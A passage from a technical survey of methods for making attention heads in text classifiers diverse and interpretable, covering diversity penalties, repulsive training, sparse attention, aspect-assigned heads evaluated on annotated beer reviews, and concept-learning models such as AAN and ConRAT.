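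In *Diversity-Based Generalization for Unsupervised Text Classification under Domain Shift*, Krishnan, Purohit and Rangwala (2020) separate heads for a different reason. A classifier trained on book reviews may rely on words that rarely appear in reviews of kitchen equipment. If its heads attend to different words, at least one is more likely to attend to words that are useful in both. Their penalty adds up the squared overlaps between pairs of heads and has no spread term. It leaves out one of the five heads so that this head can attend to any words.

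They trained on one of four kinds of Amazon review and tested on another, which gives 12 combinations. Average accuracy was 84.68% with one head, 85.57% with five and 85.98% with five heads and the penalty. The gain from the penalty is small, but accuracy rose in all 12 combinations. In one example, models trained on book reviews were tested on a favourable review of a Vornado Vortex heater. The single-head model attended to "Vortex" and "Heat" and misclassified the review, while one of the five penalized heads attended to "excellent". The example illustrates well why several heads help, but it doesn't show that the penalty was needed, because it includes no comparison with five unpenalized heads.

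### Pushing the heads' parameters apart

Chen and colleagues tried applying a penalty in three places: the parameters that produce the attention weights, the weights themselves, and the vectors that the heads pass on. In each place, they penalized a pair of heads only when the squared distance between them was below 1, so moving the heads further apart than that has no effect on the penalty. In the four-word example, the even split into two phrases has a squared distance of exactly 1, so this rule would give it no penalty, whereas P gives it a penalty of 0.5.

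Penalizing the parameters worked best on three of their four datasets. On Yelp, it raised accuracy from 65.25% to 66.55%, compared with 66.15% for penalizing the weights and 65.75% for penalizing the vectors. On SNLI, penalizing the parameters raised accuracy from 86.4% to 86.6%, while penalizing the weights or the vectors lowered it slightly.

An and colleagues also act on the parameters, but by changing the training updates rather than the loss. Their method treats the heads as particles that move toward good positions and repel one another. In Lin's classifier, a head's own parameters are its row of W₂.

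1. The model classifies a batch of texts and computes the ordinary loss.
2. For every head, the program computes the gradient, which gives the change in that head's parameters that would lower the loss fastest.
3. It computes a similarity for each pair of heads, exp(−d²/h), where d is the distance between their parameters and h sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical heads and close to 0 for distant ones.
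4. Each head's update starts from an average of all the heads' loss-lowering steps, weighted by similarity, so that nearby heads learn from each other.
5. The program adds a push away from each of the other heads. The push is weak for distant heads because their similarity is close to 0.
6. The rest of the network updates in the usual way.

Suppose two heads have one parameter each, with values 1.0 and 1.2, h is 1, and the ordinary step would be +1 for both. Their similarity is about 0.96, so the shared part of the update is (1 + 0.96)/2 = 0.98. Repulsion subtracts about 0.19 from this for the first head and adds about 0.19 for the second. The updates are about 0.79 and 1.17, which the program multiplies by a small step size. Both heads move in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gap between them widens.

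This procedure is called Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD). A second version, stochastic particle-optimization sampling (SPOS), adds each head's own gradient once more, along with random noise, which helps heads escape poor positions. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the average distance between the vectors that pairs of heads produced on the test texts.

| Training method | Age | Yelp | SNLI |
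|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.47% (0.129) | 69.3% (0.246) | 83.79% (1.293) |
| Penalty P | 81.30% (0.178) | 70.2% (0.536) | 84.55% (1.606) |
| Repulsion, SVGD | 81.82% (0.492) | 71.2% (1.602) | 84.58% (1.688) |
| Repulsion, SPOS | 82.55% (0.461) | 71.7% (1.655) | 84.76% (1.370) |

On Yelp, SPOS raised the distance almost sevenfold and accuracy by 2.4 points. In the four-star review, the heads now also attended to "downfall" and "service was passing", which help explain why the reviewer didn't give five stars. An and colleagues didn't check whether any head specialized in service across many reviews.

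Greater distance did not always go with higher accuracy. On SNLI, SPOS had the best accuracy, but its heads were closer together than those trained with P. An and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the updates without repulsion. This reached 70.1% on Yelp, almost the same as the penalty's 70.2%, so some of the gain on Yelp may come from disturbing the training rather than from keeping the heads apart.

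Repulsion between parameters avoids two drawbacks of P. It doesn't discourage a head from attending to a whole phrase, and it separates the heads' rules for choosing words, which are the same for every text. But two different rules can still pick the same word in a particular review, so the method makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Different outputs from the same words

For transformers, researchers have also tried to separate what the heads produce. In *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2018) compared three penalties in a Chinese-to-English translation model. The penalties separated the value vectors that the heads average, the positions they attend to, or their outputs. The standard model scored 24.13 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The score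 rose to 24.42 with the penalty on positions, 24.64 with the penalty on values and 24.78 with the penalty on outputs. Combining the penalties brought no further gain.

The penalty on outputs made the heads' output vectors almost perpendicular, but the positions they attended to remained as similar as before. A transformer can therefore benefit from different heads without different attention patterns, because each head has its own value matrix. This doesn't help explain a prediction with heat maps, since the maps would still look alike.

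Li and colleagues concluded that almost all heads in the standard model attend to the same positions from a positional disagreement score of only 0.007 out of 1. This score is weaker evidence than it looks. They define it as exp(−s), where s is the total overlap across the words of a sentence, so longer sentences get lower scores. In a 25-word sentence, an average overlap of 0.2 per word is enough to give 0.007. Two identical heads that each spread their weight over five words would have that overlap, but so could two heads that differ considerably. The average also includes each head's overlap with itself.

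*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) compares a standard transformer language model with one that uses differential attention, in which each head computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first. The heads of the differential model had less similar attention patterns and outputs, and importance was spread more evenly across them. Giving a model fewer and wider heads did not reduce the redundancy among heads. The subtraction cancels weight that both sets share, but it can produce negative weights, so the head's output is no longer a weighted average in the usual sense. A negative weight doesn't mean that a word is evidence against a class.

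### Weights of exactly zero

Some overlap between heads is a by-product of the softmax, which gives every word at least a little weight. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) replaced the softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give words a weight of exactly zero. The number α controls how readily it does so. At α = 1 the function is the ordinary softmax. At α = 2 it is sparsemax, a simpler function that subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1.

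In the four-word example, head 1 has scores of about 2.08, 2.30, 0 and 0. The sparsemax threshold is 1.69, so the weights are 0.39 for "food", 0.61 for "great" and zero for the other two words. Head 2 puts the same two weights on "service" and "slow". The overlap falls from 0.09 to exactly zero, and each head's heat map now marks only that head's phrase.

Correia and colleagues trained transformers for four translation tasks and let each head learn its own α between 1 and 2. Some heads became very sparse and others stayed close to the softmax. Translation quality was slightly higher than with the softmax on all four tasks, but training ran at 75% of the speed. They measured how much the heads differed with a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the heads' average weights minus the average entropy of the individual heads, so it is zero when all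 heads are identical. The heads differed more in the sparse models.

This measure can rise even if the heads have not taken on different roles. In the four-word example, it goes from 0.27 with softmax to 0.50 with sparsemax, although neither head's scores have changed. Sparse weights also can't prevent collapse by themselves. If both heads had head 1's scores, sparsemax would give both of them "food" and "great". For explanation, a sparse function is most useful when combined with something that makes the heads' scores differ, such as repulsion.

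### How many heads help

An and colleagues give a theoretical reason why accuracy should first rise and then fall as a model gets more heads. They treat each head as a sample from a probability distribution over good attention parameters. With M heads, one part of the approximation error shrinks like 1/√M, because more samples describe the distribution better. Another part grows in proportion to M, because the repulsive updates are approximate and their errors add up. The theory leaves the constants unknown, so it can't give the best number of heads. An and colleagues recommend choosing that number by testing on held-out data.

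In their own tests on Yelp, the error was lowest with about 20 heads. Standard training showed the same pattern, but with higher error and more sensitivity to the number of heads. For a small translation transformer, about 4 heads per layer worked best. Mehta and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 heads, and 15 worked best on both long Yelp reviews and film reviews, though 5 and 20 were about as good on film reviews. Chen and colleagues' more flexible heads did best on SNLI with 9 heads, the largest number they tried, so the optimum may be higher.

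These numbers depend on the model and the training method as well as on the texts. Few restaurant reviews discuss 15 or 20 aspects, so a model with the number of heads that gives the best accuracy will usually have more heads than a review has aspects. Any method that keeps all the heads apart then has to split an aspect among several heads or direct some heads to words that have little to do with the rating.

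## Heads assigned to named aspects

A diversity penalty makes heads differ in what they attend to but doesn't determine which aspect each one covers. Separate labels for each aspect can. If reviewers rate the food and the service separately, a designer can build one head per aspect and train it to predict that aspect's rating. Readers then don't have to guess a head's name from its heat maps. (A later section covers designs that give each class its own head.) But a head trained on service ratings may not attend to words about the service. Most tests of whether such heads attend to their assigned aspect use the same collection of beer reviews.

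### The beer reviews

In *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers from the website BeerAdvocate. Reviewers write free text and give up to five stars each for appearance, smell, taste and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), plus an overall rating. The ratings don't show which words belong to which aspect, so the team also needed people to label sentences.

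The team first used workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 reviews, or 9,245 sentences, but the workers agreed with the team's own labels on only about 30% of the sentences. With five labels to choose from, random answers would have matched 20%. The team then hired two people who could answer simple questions about beer. Both labelled all 1,000 reviews, which took about 40 hours, and the two agreed on about 94% of the sentences. Later papers use 994 of these reviews as a test set.

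The experts marked what each sentence is about, not which words justify the rating, so if a model picks "the" from a sentence about smell, the word counts as correct for smell. Precision on these marks measures whether a head picks words from sentences about its assigned aspect, but not whether those words justify the rating.

Beer reviews are also unusually easy to divide by aspect. Many reviewers mark each aspect with a cue such as "smell:" or "a:", and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) used these cues to extract single-aspect passages automatically. *Comparing Without Saying* (2026), which introduced a newer set of beer reviews, found that each aspect has its own nouns but that the adjectives overlap heavily. "Nice" occurs 356 times with appearance, 129 with smell, 87 with palate and 207 with taste. Even in these reviews, it is therefore hard to match a head to an aspect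 if the head attends only to opinion words.

### How correlated ratings mislead a model

People who like a beer's smell usually like its taste too. McAuley and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.64 between the ratings, and Antognini and colleagues report 0.72 for the four aspects, excluding the overall rating. As a result, any word that marks a good or bad beer helps predict every rating. "Skunky" describes only smell, but McAuley and colleagues found it among the strongest predictors of a one-star rating for every aspect.

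They also tried predicting each aspect's rating from only the sentences about that aspect. The error was 32% higher than with the whole review, even when the sentence labels were accurate. The words about other aspects therefore help predict a rating, and training a head only to predict well pushes it towards them. Their best model used each aspect's own sentences and added separate terms for how often pairs of ratings occur together, so it could use the correlation between ratings without treating "skunky" as a word about taste.

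Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, changed the training data instead. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression to predict its rating from the other four, and kept the reviews with the largest errors. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, in which that aspect's rating often differs from the others. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 0.5.

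On these decorrelated subsets, they trained a separate rationale model for each aspect. In each model, one network selects words and a second predicts the rating from those words alone. The loss penalizes long or broken-up selections. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention classifier.

The correlation's effect is clearest when the model stays the same and the data change. *MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) lists results for a later version of Lei's rationale model that predicts positive or negative instead of a score. In both rows below, the model selects 10% to 12% of the words.

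| Training data | Precision, appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelated | 72.0% | 70.5% | 53.1% |
| Original | 32.4% | 44.8% | 24.6% |

### A distribution over aspects for each word

Antognini and colleagues wanted a model that could learn from the original data and explain all the aspects at once. For each word, their Multi-Target Masker distributes a total probability of 1 over the aspects, whereas an attention head normally distributes a total weight of 1 over the words.

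1. A recurrent network computes a hidden state for each word.
2. A small layer turns each hidden state into a probability for every aspect and for one extra option, "irrelevant". A sampling step called Gumbel-softmax keeps most of the probability on one or two options.
3. For each aspect, the model makes a copy of the review in which it multiplies every word vector by the word's probability for that aspect. It makes no copy for "irrelevant".
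4. A convolutional encoder, shared by all aspects, turns each copy into one vector.
5. A separate classifier for each aspect predicts a positive or negative rating from that vector.

The rationale for an aspect consists of the words for which that aspect is the most probable option. For "food great service slow", the probabilities might be:

| Word | Food | Service | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
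| food | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| great | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| service | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| slow | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Each row sums to 1, so the more of the probability for "great" goes to food, the less remains for service. The model therefore needs no separate diversity penalty. If a review never mentions an aspect, that aspect's column can be close to zero throughout, whereas an attention head's weights must still sum to 1 across the words. The drawback is that a word that relates to several aspects, such as "room" in the hotel sentence quoted earlier, has to split its probability among them.

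Competition alone was not enough. Antognini and colleagues report that training on the ratings alone gives meaningless masks, so they used a loss with three terms:

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ_sel ℓ_sel + λ_cont ℓ_cont

The first term adds up the classification losses for all aspects. The second compares a target, 0.15 for beer reviews, with the average probability that a word is relevant to any aspect. The third is −log(1 − p), where p is the average change in probability from one word to the next, so it favours unbroken stretches. In the example, p is 0.17, mostly from the step between "great" and "service". If the words came in the order "food service great slow", p would be 0.39. Both λs are 0.03 for beer reviews.

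The next table gives precision on the expert marks. All models selected about 7% of the words for smell and palate and 13% to 14% for appearance, except the sparse heads, which selected 4% to 5%.

| Model | Training data | Smell | Palate | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one model per aspect | Decorrelated | 88.4% | 65.3% | 80.6% |
| Lei's rationale model, one per aspect | Decorrelated | 95.1% | 80.2% | 96.3% |
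| One attention head per aspect | Original | 51.3% | 32.9% | 44.9% |
| One sparse attention head per aspect | Original | 87.0% | 42.8% | 74.5% |
| Multi-Target Masker | Original | 96.6% | 81.7% | 96.7% |

The third row shows the plain design, in which only the aspect labels tie each head to its aspect. Between half and two thirds of the words these heads selected came from sentences about something else. Sparse weights help a great deal for smell and appearance, though partly because the heads then select fewer words. The masker, trained on the original data, did slightly better than Lei's models did with decorrelated data.

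The predictions show none of this. On beer reviews, the masker's average F1 for predicting the ratings was 78.55, and the plain attention heads scored 78.50. On hotel reviews, the plain heads scored slightly higher, 90.21 against 89.94. Even a model that predicts one sentiment for the whole review and assigns it to every aspect scored 73.0 on beer and 85.9 on hotels, so a good score on correlated ratings is very weak evidence that a model distinguishes the aspects.

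Antognini and colleagues got their best prediction scores, 78.94 and 90.79, by training a simple classifier on word vectors with the masks attached as extra features. They also count this version as interpretable, but its classifier receives every word at full strength, so the masks no longer limit which words a prediction can depend on. The original masker only partly limits that dependence, because it weakens a word with a probability of 0.05 but does not remove it.

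### A special token for each aspect

MARE, Jiang and colleagues' model, removes words completely and lets a word belong to several aspects. It adds one special token per aspect to the front of the text and runs the combined sequence through BERT. Each special token starts as a copy of BERT's usual classification token.

1. In the first layers, all words and special tokens attend to one another as usual.
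2. From the ninth layer on, the model computes a query from each aspect's special token and a key from every word, using separate parameters for each aspect. Their match determines whether the aspect keeps the word (1) or drops it (0).
3. The model allows two words to attend to each other only if at least one aspect keeps both. It sets all other attention weights to zero.
4. Each special token gathers information from its own aspect's words, and a classifier predicts the aspect's rating from it.

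For "food great service slow", the 16 attention weights between words fall into four blocks of four. MARE keeps the block that links "food" with "great" and the block that links "service" with "slow", and sets the other two to zero. An earlier method only stopped words from attending to dropped words. That works for one aspect, but with several, the service token can still attend to the words kept for food. When Jiang and colleagues used the earlier method in MARE, F1 on the expert marks fell from 92.5 to 69.4 for appearance, from 92.0 to 68.6 for smell and from 82.0 to 3.9 for palate.

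The separation is incomplete. Deletion starts only at the ninth layer, so the hidden state for "slow" may already contain information about the food. If two aspects share a word, that word can also attend to both sets of words and pass information between them in the next layer.

MARE's loss has much the same parts as the masker's:

L = L_CE + β L_sparse + γ L_cont

L_CE is the classification loss. L_sparse is the absolute difference between the share of words kept and a target share, averaged over the layers, and L_cont counts switches between kept and dropped words. Each training batch covers a single aspect, because each hotel review is labeled for only one. Training this way took 25.8 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 34.5 for training on all aspects together, and gave slightly better rationales.

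Each baseline trains a separate model for each aspect. The baselines are Lei's model, five refinements of it (DMR, A2R, FR, MGR and DR, of which DR did best) and YOFO, which deletes words step by step inside a pretrained transformer. The table shows precision / recall / F1 against the expert marks. The models were trained on decorrelated data and selected about as much text as the experts marked.

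| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei's model | 72.0 / 72.7 / 72.3 | 59.0 / 57.2 / 58.1 | 63.1 / 68.2 / 65.5 | 65.6 |
| DR | 84.3 / 84.8 / 84.5 | 77.2 / 77.5 / 77.3 | 65.1 / 69.8 / 67.4 | 76.4 |
| YOFO | 91.3 / 87.1 / 89.2 | 94.3 / 87.9 / 91.0 | 79.5 / 79.0 / 79.2 | 86.5 |
| MARE | 95.4 / 89.7 / 92.5 | 93.9 / 90.2 / 92.0 | 82.2 / 81.9 / 82.0 | 88.8 |

YOFO, which still needs a separate model for each aspect, scores 10.1 points higher than DR, and MARE scores 2.3 points higher than YOFO. Jiang and colleagues credit MARE's gain over YOFO to useful correlations between aspects. They may be right, but MARE trains on one aspect at a time, so training on one aspect can improve results on another only through the BERT parameters they share.

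MARE also performs well on the original, correlated data. With about a tenth of the words selected, its precision was 99.0% for appearance, 97.5% for smell and 81.6% for palate. The Multi-Target Masker isn't among the paper's listed baselines, and the two models' published scores are for selections of different lengths.

These scores come almost entirely from favourable reviews. Of the test reviews with a clear appearance rating, 923 are positive and 13 are negative. Always answering "positive" would be right 98.6% of the time, while MARE, which was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, was right 85.6% of the time. With so few negative reviews, the marks can barely be used to test whether a model finds the words behind a bad rating.

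The hotel test set is balanced, and the rationales there are much worse. MARE's average F1 was 56.7, just above YOFO's 56.0. Perfect accuracy evidently doesn't require a precise rationale. For cleanliness, MARE predicted every rating correctly although more than half of the words it selected lay outside the marked text, but some of those words may be relevant ones that the annotators missed.

### Roles fixed by rule

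Another way to assign heads is to fix in advance which words each one can attend to. Wang, Hansen and colleagues (2020) did this for transformer heads in *Multi-Head Self-Attention with Role-Guided Masks*. They add a matrix to the attention scores before the softmax, with 0 for each allowed pair of words and −∞ for each forbidden pair, so forbidden pairs get a weight of exactly zero.

Each layer has five guided heads and one or three free ones. The guided heads can use only:

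- the rarest tenth of the words in the text
- punctuation and other separators
- words that are grammatically linked to the word being updated
- words in four major grammatical relations (subject, object, and adjectives or adverbs that modify another word)
- the word itself and its immediate neighbours

On six classification datasets, the guided model was 0.6 to 2.4 points more accurate than a standard transformer. Removing any one role lowered the average accuracy, and removing the four major relations lowered it most. Wang and colleagues tested only accuracy, not whether the roles help people understand a prediction.

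Unlike aspect labels, a rule guarantees that a head stays within its role in every text. But the roles are grammatical, so a single head can mix aspects. In "The waiter was rude, but the pizza was excellent", a head for subjects would cover both "waiter" (service) and "pizza" (food). A rule for service would need a list of service words or a program that recognises them, and much of the explanation would then come from that list or program.

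### Methods from 2025

Two recent methods went back to training one model per aspect. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from the fact that a better encoder can give worse rationales. With Lei's method, replacing a small recurrent network with BERT lowered F1 for the smell aspect from 41.8 to 32.0. Yuan, Hu and colleagues found that the hidden states of different words become very similar in BERT's last layer, which makes it hard to select only some of them.

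Their model therefore selects words in BERT's middle layers and uses the later layers to predict. On the original beer data, with about a tenth of the words selected, its precision was 96.5% for appearance, 86.0% for smell and 62.8% for palate. These scores are well above those of Lei's model but below MARE's on all three aspects. With a fifth of the words selected, the model and MARE are about equal.

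Yuan and colleagues also trained a classifier on appearance alone and found that it could predict smell and palate, more accurately with BERT than with a recurrent network. They attribute this to correlation between the aspects. Shared vocabulary could explain part of it, since a classifier that has learned to treat "nice" as praise can use the word for any aspect.

Decorrelated data don't solve every problem either. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that selected a single full stop as its rationale for a positive appearance rating. The network that selects words can itself create a link between full stops and positive ratings. If it happens to pick full stops more often in positive reviews, the network that predicts the rating learns to use them as a positive signal, which in turn trains the first network to keep picking them.

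Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review to show that meaningless selections can be enough for a predictor to fit the labels. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised some of the fragments. As a remedy, they train a third network to find selections that push the predictor towards the wrong class, and then train the predictor to favour no class on those selections.

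Large language models can also write out a rationale when asked. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) tried this on beer reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using two worked examples and further training. The model usually kept to the requested format, but the length of its rationales could not be controlled. Such a rationale is generated text and, unlike a mask, does not limit what the prediction can use.

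### The price of aspect labels

Beer drinkers provide aspect ratings for free, but most websites require only an overall rating. Of the audiobook reviews McAuley and colleagues collected, 10,989 had ratings for the author, the narrator and the book overall, while 199,810 had an overall rating but lacked an author rating, a narrator rating or both. People may also rate an aspect without writing about it. Toy reviews, for example, rarely discuss durability or educational value, even though the site asks for ratings of both. An attention head assigned to durability would then have to predict the durability rating from words about something else.

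Sentence-level annotations are even scarcer. *XAI-enhanced Comparative Opinion Mining via Aspect-based Scoring and Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tests its model on only one set of beer reviews, citing the difficulty of getting specialised annotations. In that set, sentences that don't mention a given aspect vastly outnumber those that do. Reviewers discuss palate least often, and nearly all the models above have their lowest precision on it.

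A fixed list of aspects also leaves some out. The decorrelated beer data have no taste ratings, but the reviewers still wrote about taste. When Antognini and colleagues trained plain attention heads on these data, the word most typical of the smell head was "taste". The Multi-Target Masker can label such words "irrelevant", and "taste" was not among its ten most typical words for smell. But the "irrelevant" label then covers both filler words and opinions that matter to the reviewer, and the explanation doesn't distinguish between them.

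Learning aspects without labels avoids the fixed list but brings back the problem of naming them. *ELIXIR* (2025), which presents a recommendation model trained on aspect ratings for hotels and beers, notes that such aspects are hard to match to named ones. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) learned its concepts from overall beer ratings and had to match them to the named aspects by hand.

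## Heads that find concepts from class labels alone

Most reviews and news articles have only one overall label, so there are no service ratings to train a service head on. A model can still find concepts, which are candidate aspects without names, while it learns to predict the overall label. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls this unsupervised concept learning and describes the class labels as weak supervision. Training on these labels leads heads to attend to words that help separate the classes, but it doesn't determine how the heads divide those words. Designers therefore add structure or extra loss terms that favour concepts recurring across texts.

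### A second layer of attention over the heads

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, built the Abstraction-Aggregation Network (AAN) for this purpose. It puts two layers of attention on top of an encoder such as BERT. In the first layer, each head is meant to collect the keywords of one concept. Head k has a learned query vector gₖ, which it compares with the hidden state hₜ of every word:

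αₖₜ = exp(gₖ · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(gₖ · hₛ)

vₖ = Σₜ αₖₜ hₜ

The second layer has a single head, which scores the vectors vₖ and averages them into one document vector d:

uₖ = g · tanh(Wvₖ + b)

βₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

d = Σₖ βₖ vₖ

Lin and colleagues' classifier applies a shared matrix and a tanh before it scores a word. Shi and colleagues left both out of the first layer, so a word's score is the dot product of the query and the word's hidden state. With the hidden states from the earlier example, "food great service slow", a query of (1, 1) gives "food" and "great" a score of 2 and the other two words a score of −2. The attention weights are then about 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. Words with similar hidden states get similar scores, so Shi and colleagues regard the query as the centre of a cluster of hidden states, and the cluster as a concept.

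This is a loose kind of clustering. Ordinary clustering assigns every point to its nearest centre, but two of the AAN's heads can attend to the same word, and a head must attend to some word even when none in the text is near its query.

A word's share of the document vector combines both layers:

aₜ = Σₖ βₖ αₖₜ

One of the test articles describes the advertising campaign of a Boston investment firm. A head with a β of 0.180 puts 0.52 of its weight on the occurrences of "boston", and another with a β of 0.116 puts all of its weight there. Together they give "boston" 0.180 × 0.52 + 0.116 × 1 ≈ 0.21 of the total. A third head puts 0.84 of its weight on "investment", but its β is only 0.047, so it gives that word only about 0.04.

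Two further measures keep multiple heads in use and their concepts distinct. The loss includes a version of Lin and colleagues' diversity penalty, and training applies dropout to the second layer, randomly setting some of the β values to zero. Without dropout, one head can dominate. In one such run, a single head had an average β of 0.82 on sports articles, and the next highest average was 0.09. With a dropout rate of 0.02, the highest average was 0.18. The rate has to stay low because, if heads are dropped often, other heads learn the same keywords to compensate, and the concepts become less distinct.

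### Keyword lists for a whole corpus

A heat map covers one text, and readers can always find a text in which the model attends to a comma. Shi and colleagues therefore add up the attention over the whole training set. (Such lists are older than the AAN. *Low Rank Factorization for Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) listed top attended words by star rating, among them "rudest" for one star and "trust" for five.) The score of word w for class l is

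score(w, l) = (total weight aₜ on w in texts that the model assigns to l) / (count of w in all training texts + γ)

The count in the denominator keeps commas and words like "the" from leading the list just because they are frequent. The constant γ, set to 1,000, keeps rare words from leading it because they happened to get a high weight once or twice. The score uses the model's predictions rather than the true labels, since the aim is to explain the model.

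Replacing aₜ with αₖₜ gives a separate list for head k. The table shows the first four entries for five of the ten heads in a model trained on news.

| Head | Articles classified as business | Articles classified as sports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | economy, retailer, company, startup | quarterback, player, striker, champion |
| 2 | economist, executive, spokesman, analyst | coach, manager, commissioner, boss |
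| 4 | financial, economic, banking, auto | baseball, basketball, nba, nfl |
| 8 | inc, corp, massachusetts, boston | jr, a quotation mark, n, j |
| 9 | boston, massachusetts, cambridge, washington | philadelphia, indianapolis, boston, tampa |

Heads 2 and 9 are the best evidence that concepts can emerge from class labels. The model was trained without labels for occupations or places, yet both lists for head 2 contain occupations and both lists for head 9 contain places. Head 1 is less convincing because Shi and colleagues call it "terminology", a name broad enough to cover companies in one class and athletes in another.

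The business lists of heads 4, 6 and 7 all include "banking" and "economic". The diversity penalty can't prevent this, because it only compares the heads' weights on word positions within one text.

Heads 3, 5 and 10 collect mostly punctuation and fragments of words. Shi and colleagues say these meaningless concepts have the least influence, which is true of heads 3 and 10. But in business articles, head 5 had an average β of 0.056, slightly more than the occupations head's 0.054.

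The lists make flaws in the data easy to spot. "Boston" and "massachusetts" rank high for business because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. The digits 8, 7 and 9 are among the strongest words for a positive film review because reviewers write things like "8 out of 10". Someone looking at heat maps one at a time could easily miss both patterns.

### Predicting the model's labels from its keywords

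Shi and colleagues trained the AAN on 50,000 news articles in five categories from the Newsroom collection, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 40,000 Amazon reviews of beauty products, keeping a tenth of each for testing. To check whether the keywords matter, they built a naive Bayes classifier, which ignores word order and needs only the keyword scores.

1. It takes the five words with the highest combined weights in a test text.
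2. For each class, it looks up the five words' scores and adds a constant to each (1.2 for news and 1 for reviews).
3. It multiplies the five results and chooses the class with the largest product.

| | Newsroom | IMDB | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ten-head AAN | 84.4% | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Agreement with a single-head model | 84.0% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| AAN's error rate when the two agree | 5.6% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
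| AAN's error rate when they disagree | 20.2% | 21.2% | 16.0% |

The agreement shows that five highly weighted words are usually enough to guess the model's label. The last two rows also suggest a practical use for disagreement, which is a good warning that the prediction may be wrong.

The check can't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the keywords are important to the model's predictions, or their claim that the relationship is causal, because it never changes a text and runs the model again. Two accurate classifiers agree on most texts whatever each relies on. Judging from the figures for Newsroom, both were right about 80% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the agreement. The model's mistakes are more informative. When the model was wrong, the word-count classifier gave the same wrong label about 60% of the time. With five categories, that is hard to explain by chance,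 though an article about a technology startup might mislead any two classifiers in the same way.

The check also provides no evidence for the concepts. It adds up the weights from all heads, so shuffling the same words among the heads would give much the same result, and the single-head model does equally well.

### Snippets that must not overlap

ConRAT, the model in *Rationalization through Concepts*, replaces the spread-out weights with binary selections. Each concept is an unbroken snippet of fixed length ℓ.

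1. For each concept, a recurrent network scores every position in the review as a possible starting point, picks one and keeps the ℓ words from there.
2. A selector decides whether the review discusses the concept at all, setting sₖ to 1 or 0.
3. A second recurrent network processes each snippet separately and computes a list of class scores, Pₖ.
4. The model adds these up as Σₖ wₖsₖPₖ, where wₖ is a learned weight for concept k, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

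The loss has two terms that encourage the snippets to differ. The overlap term is ‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖², where ℓ is the snippet length and each row of M has ones for the words one concept keeps and zeros for the rest. Two ten-word snippets that share three words add 2 × 3² = 18 to this term. The term resembles Lin and colleagues' penalty but doesn't push a concept towards a single word, because the snippet length is fixed. The diversity term is the average cosine similarity between the concepts' vectors. It is needed because five snippets from different sentences could all praise the smell without overlapping.

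ConRAT was tested on the 994 beer reviews that experts had annotated. ConRAT learned only from overall ratings, while every other method trained a separate model for each aspect on that aspect's ratings. InvRAT, the strongest of the other methods, is designed to exclude words whose link to the label is spurious. The table shows the average F1 over five categories (the four aspects and the overall impression).

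| Snippet length | ConRAT | InvRAT | Lei's rationale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 17.5 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| 10 words | 28.0 | 25.5 | 23.2 |
| 20 words | 44.9 | 34.8 | 24.9 |

ConRAT, which was trained without aspect labels, beat models that had them, but those models did badly here because they learned from correlated ratings. Aspect labels evidently still help a great deal when a model uses them well. The Multi-Target Masker, which learns all the aspect ratings together, had a precision above 80% for appearance, smell and palate on the same marked reviews, while ConRAT's precision with 20-word snippets was 57.8%, 31.9% and 29.0%.

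Two steps before scoring also helped ConRAT. It kept only the five of its ten learned concepts whose snippets overlapped least, and these were matched to aspects by hand. With 20 concepts instead of ten, F1 fell from 44.9 to 32.8. This is unsurprising, since 20 snippets of 20 words total 400 words and the average review has 184.

The overlap and diversity loss terms both improve the explanation. With five concepts and ten-word snippets, removing the overlap term lowered F1 from 26.9 to 18.4, and removing the diversity term lowered it to 17.0. Accuracy rose by more than a point in both cases. This suggests a slight trade-off between accurate predictions and well-separated concepts, with training on class labels alone favouring accuracy.

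The best snippet length also depends on the test. ConRAT never learned from aspect ratings, but its snippets' scores can predict each aspect's sentiment. These predictions were right 84% to 92% of the time with 10-word snippets, but only 68% to 81% with 20-word snippets, which matched the marked text best.

### Topics with fixed vectors

ConRAT's two extra loss terms compare concepts within one review, and nothing in the loss requires concept 3, for example, to be about smell in every review. Two classifiers from 2022 tie a concept to something that stays the same across texts.

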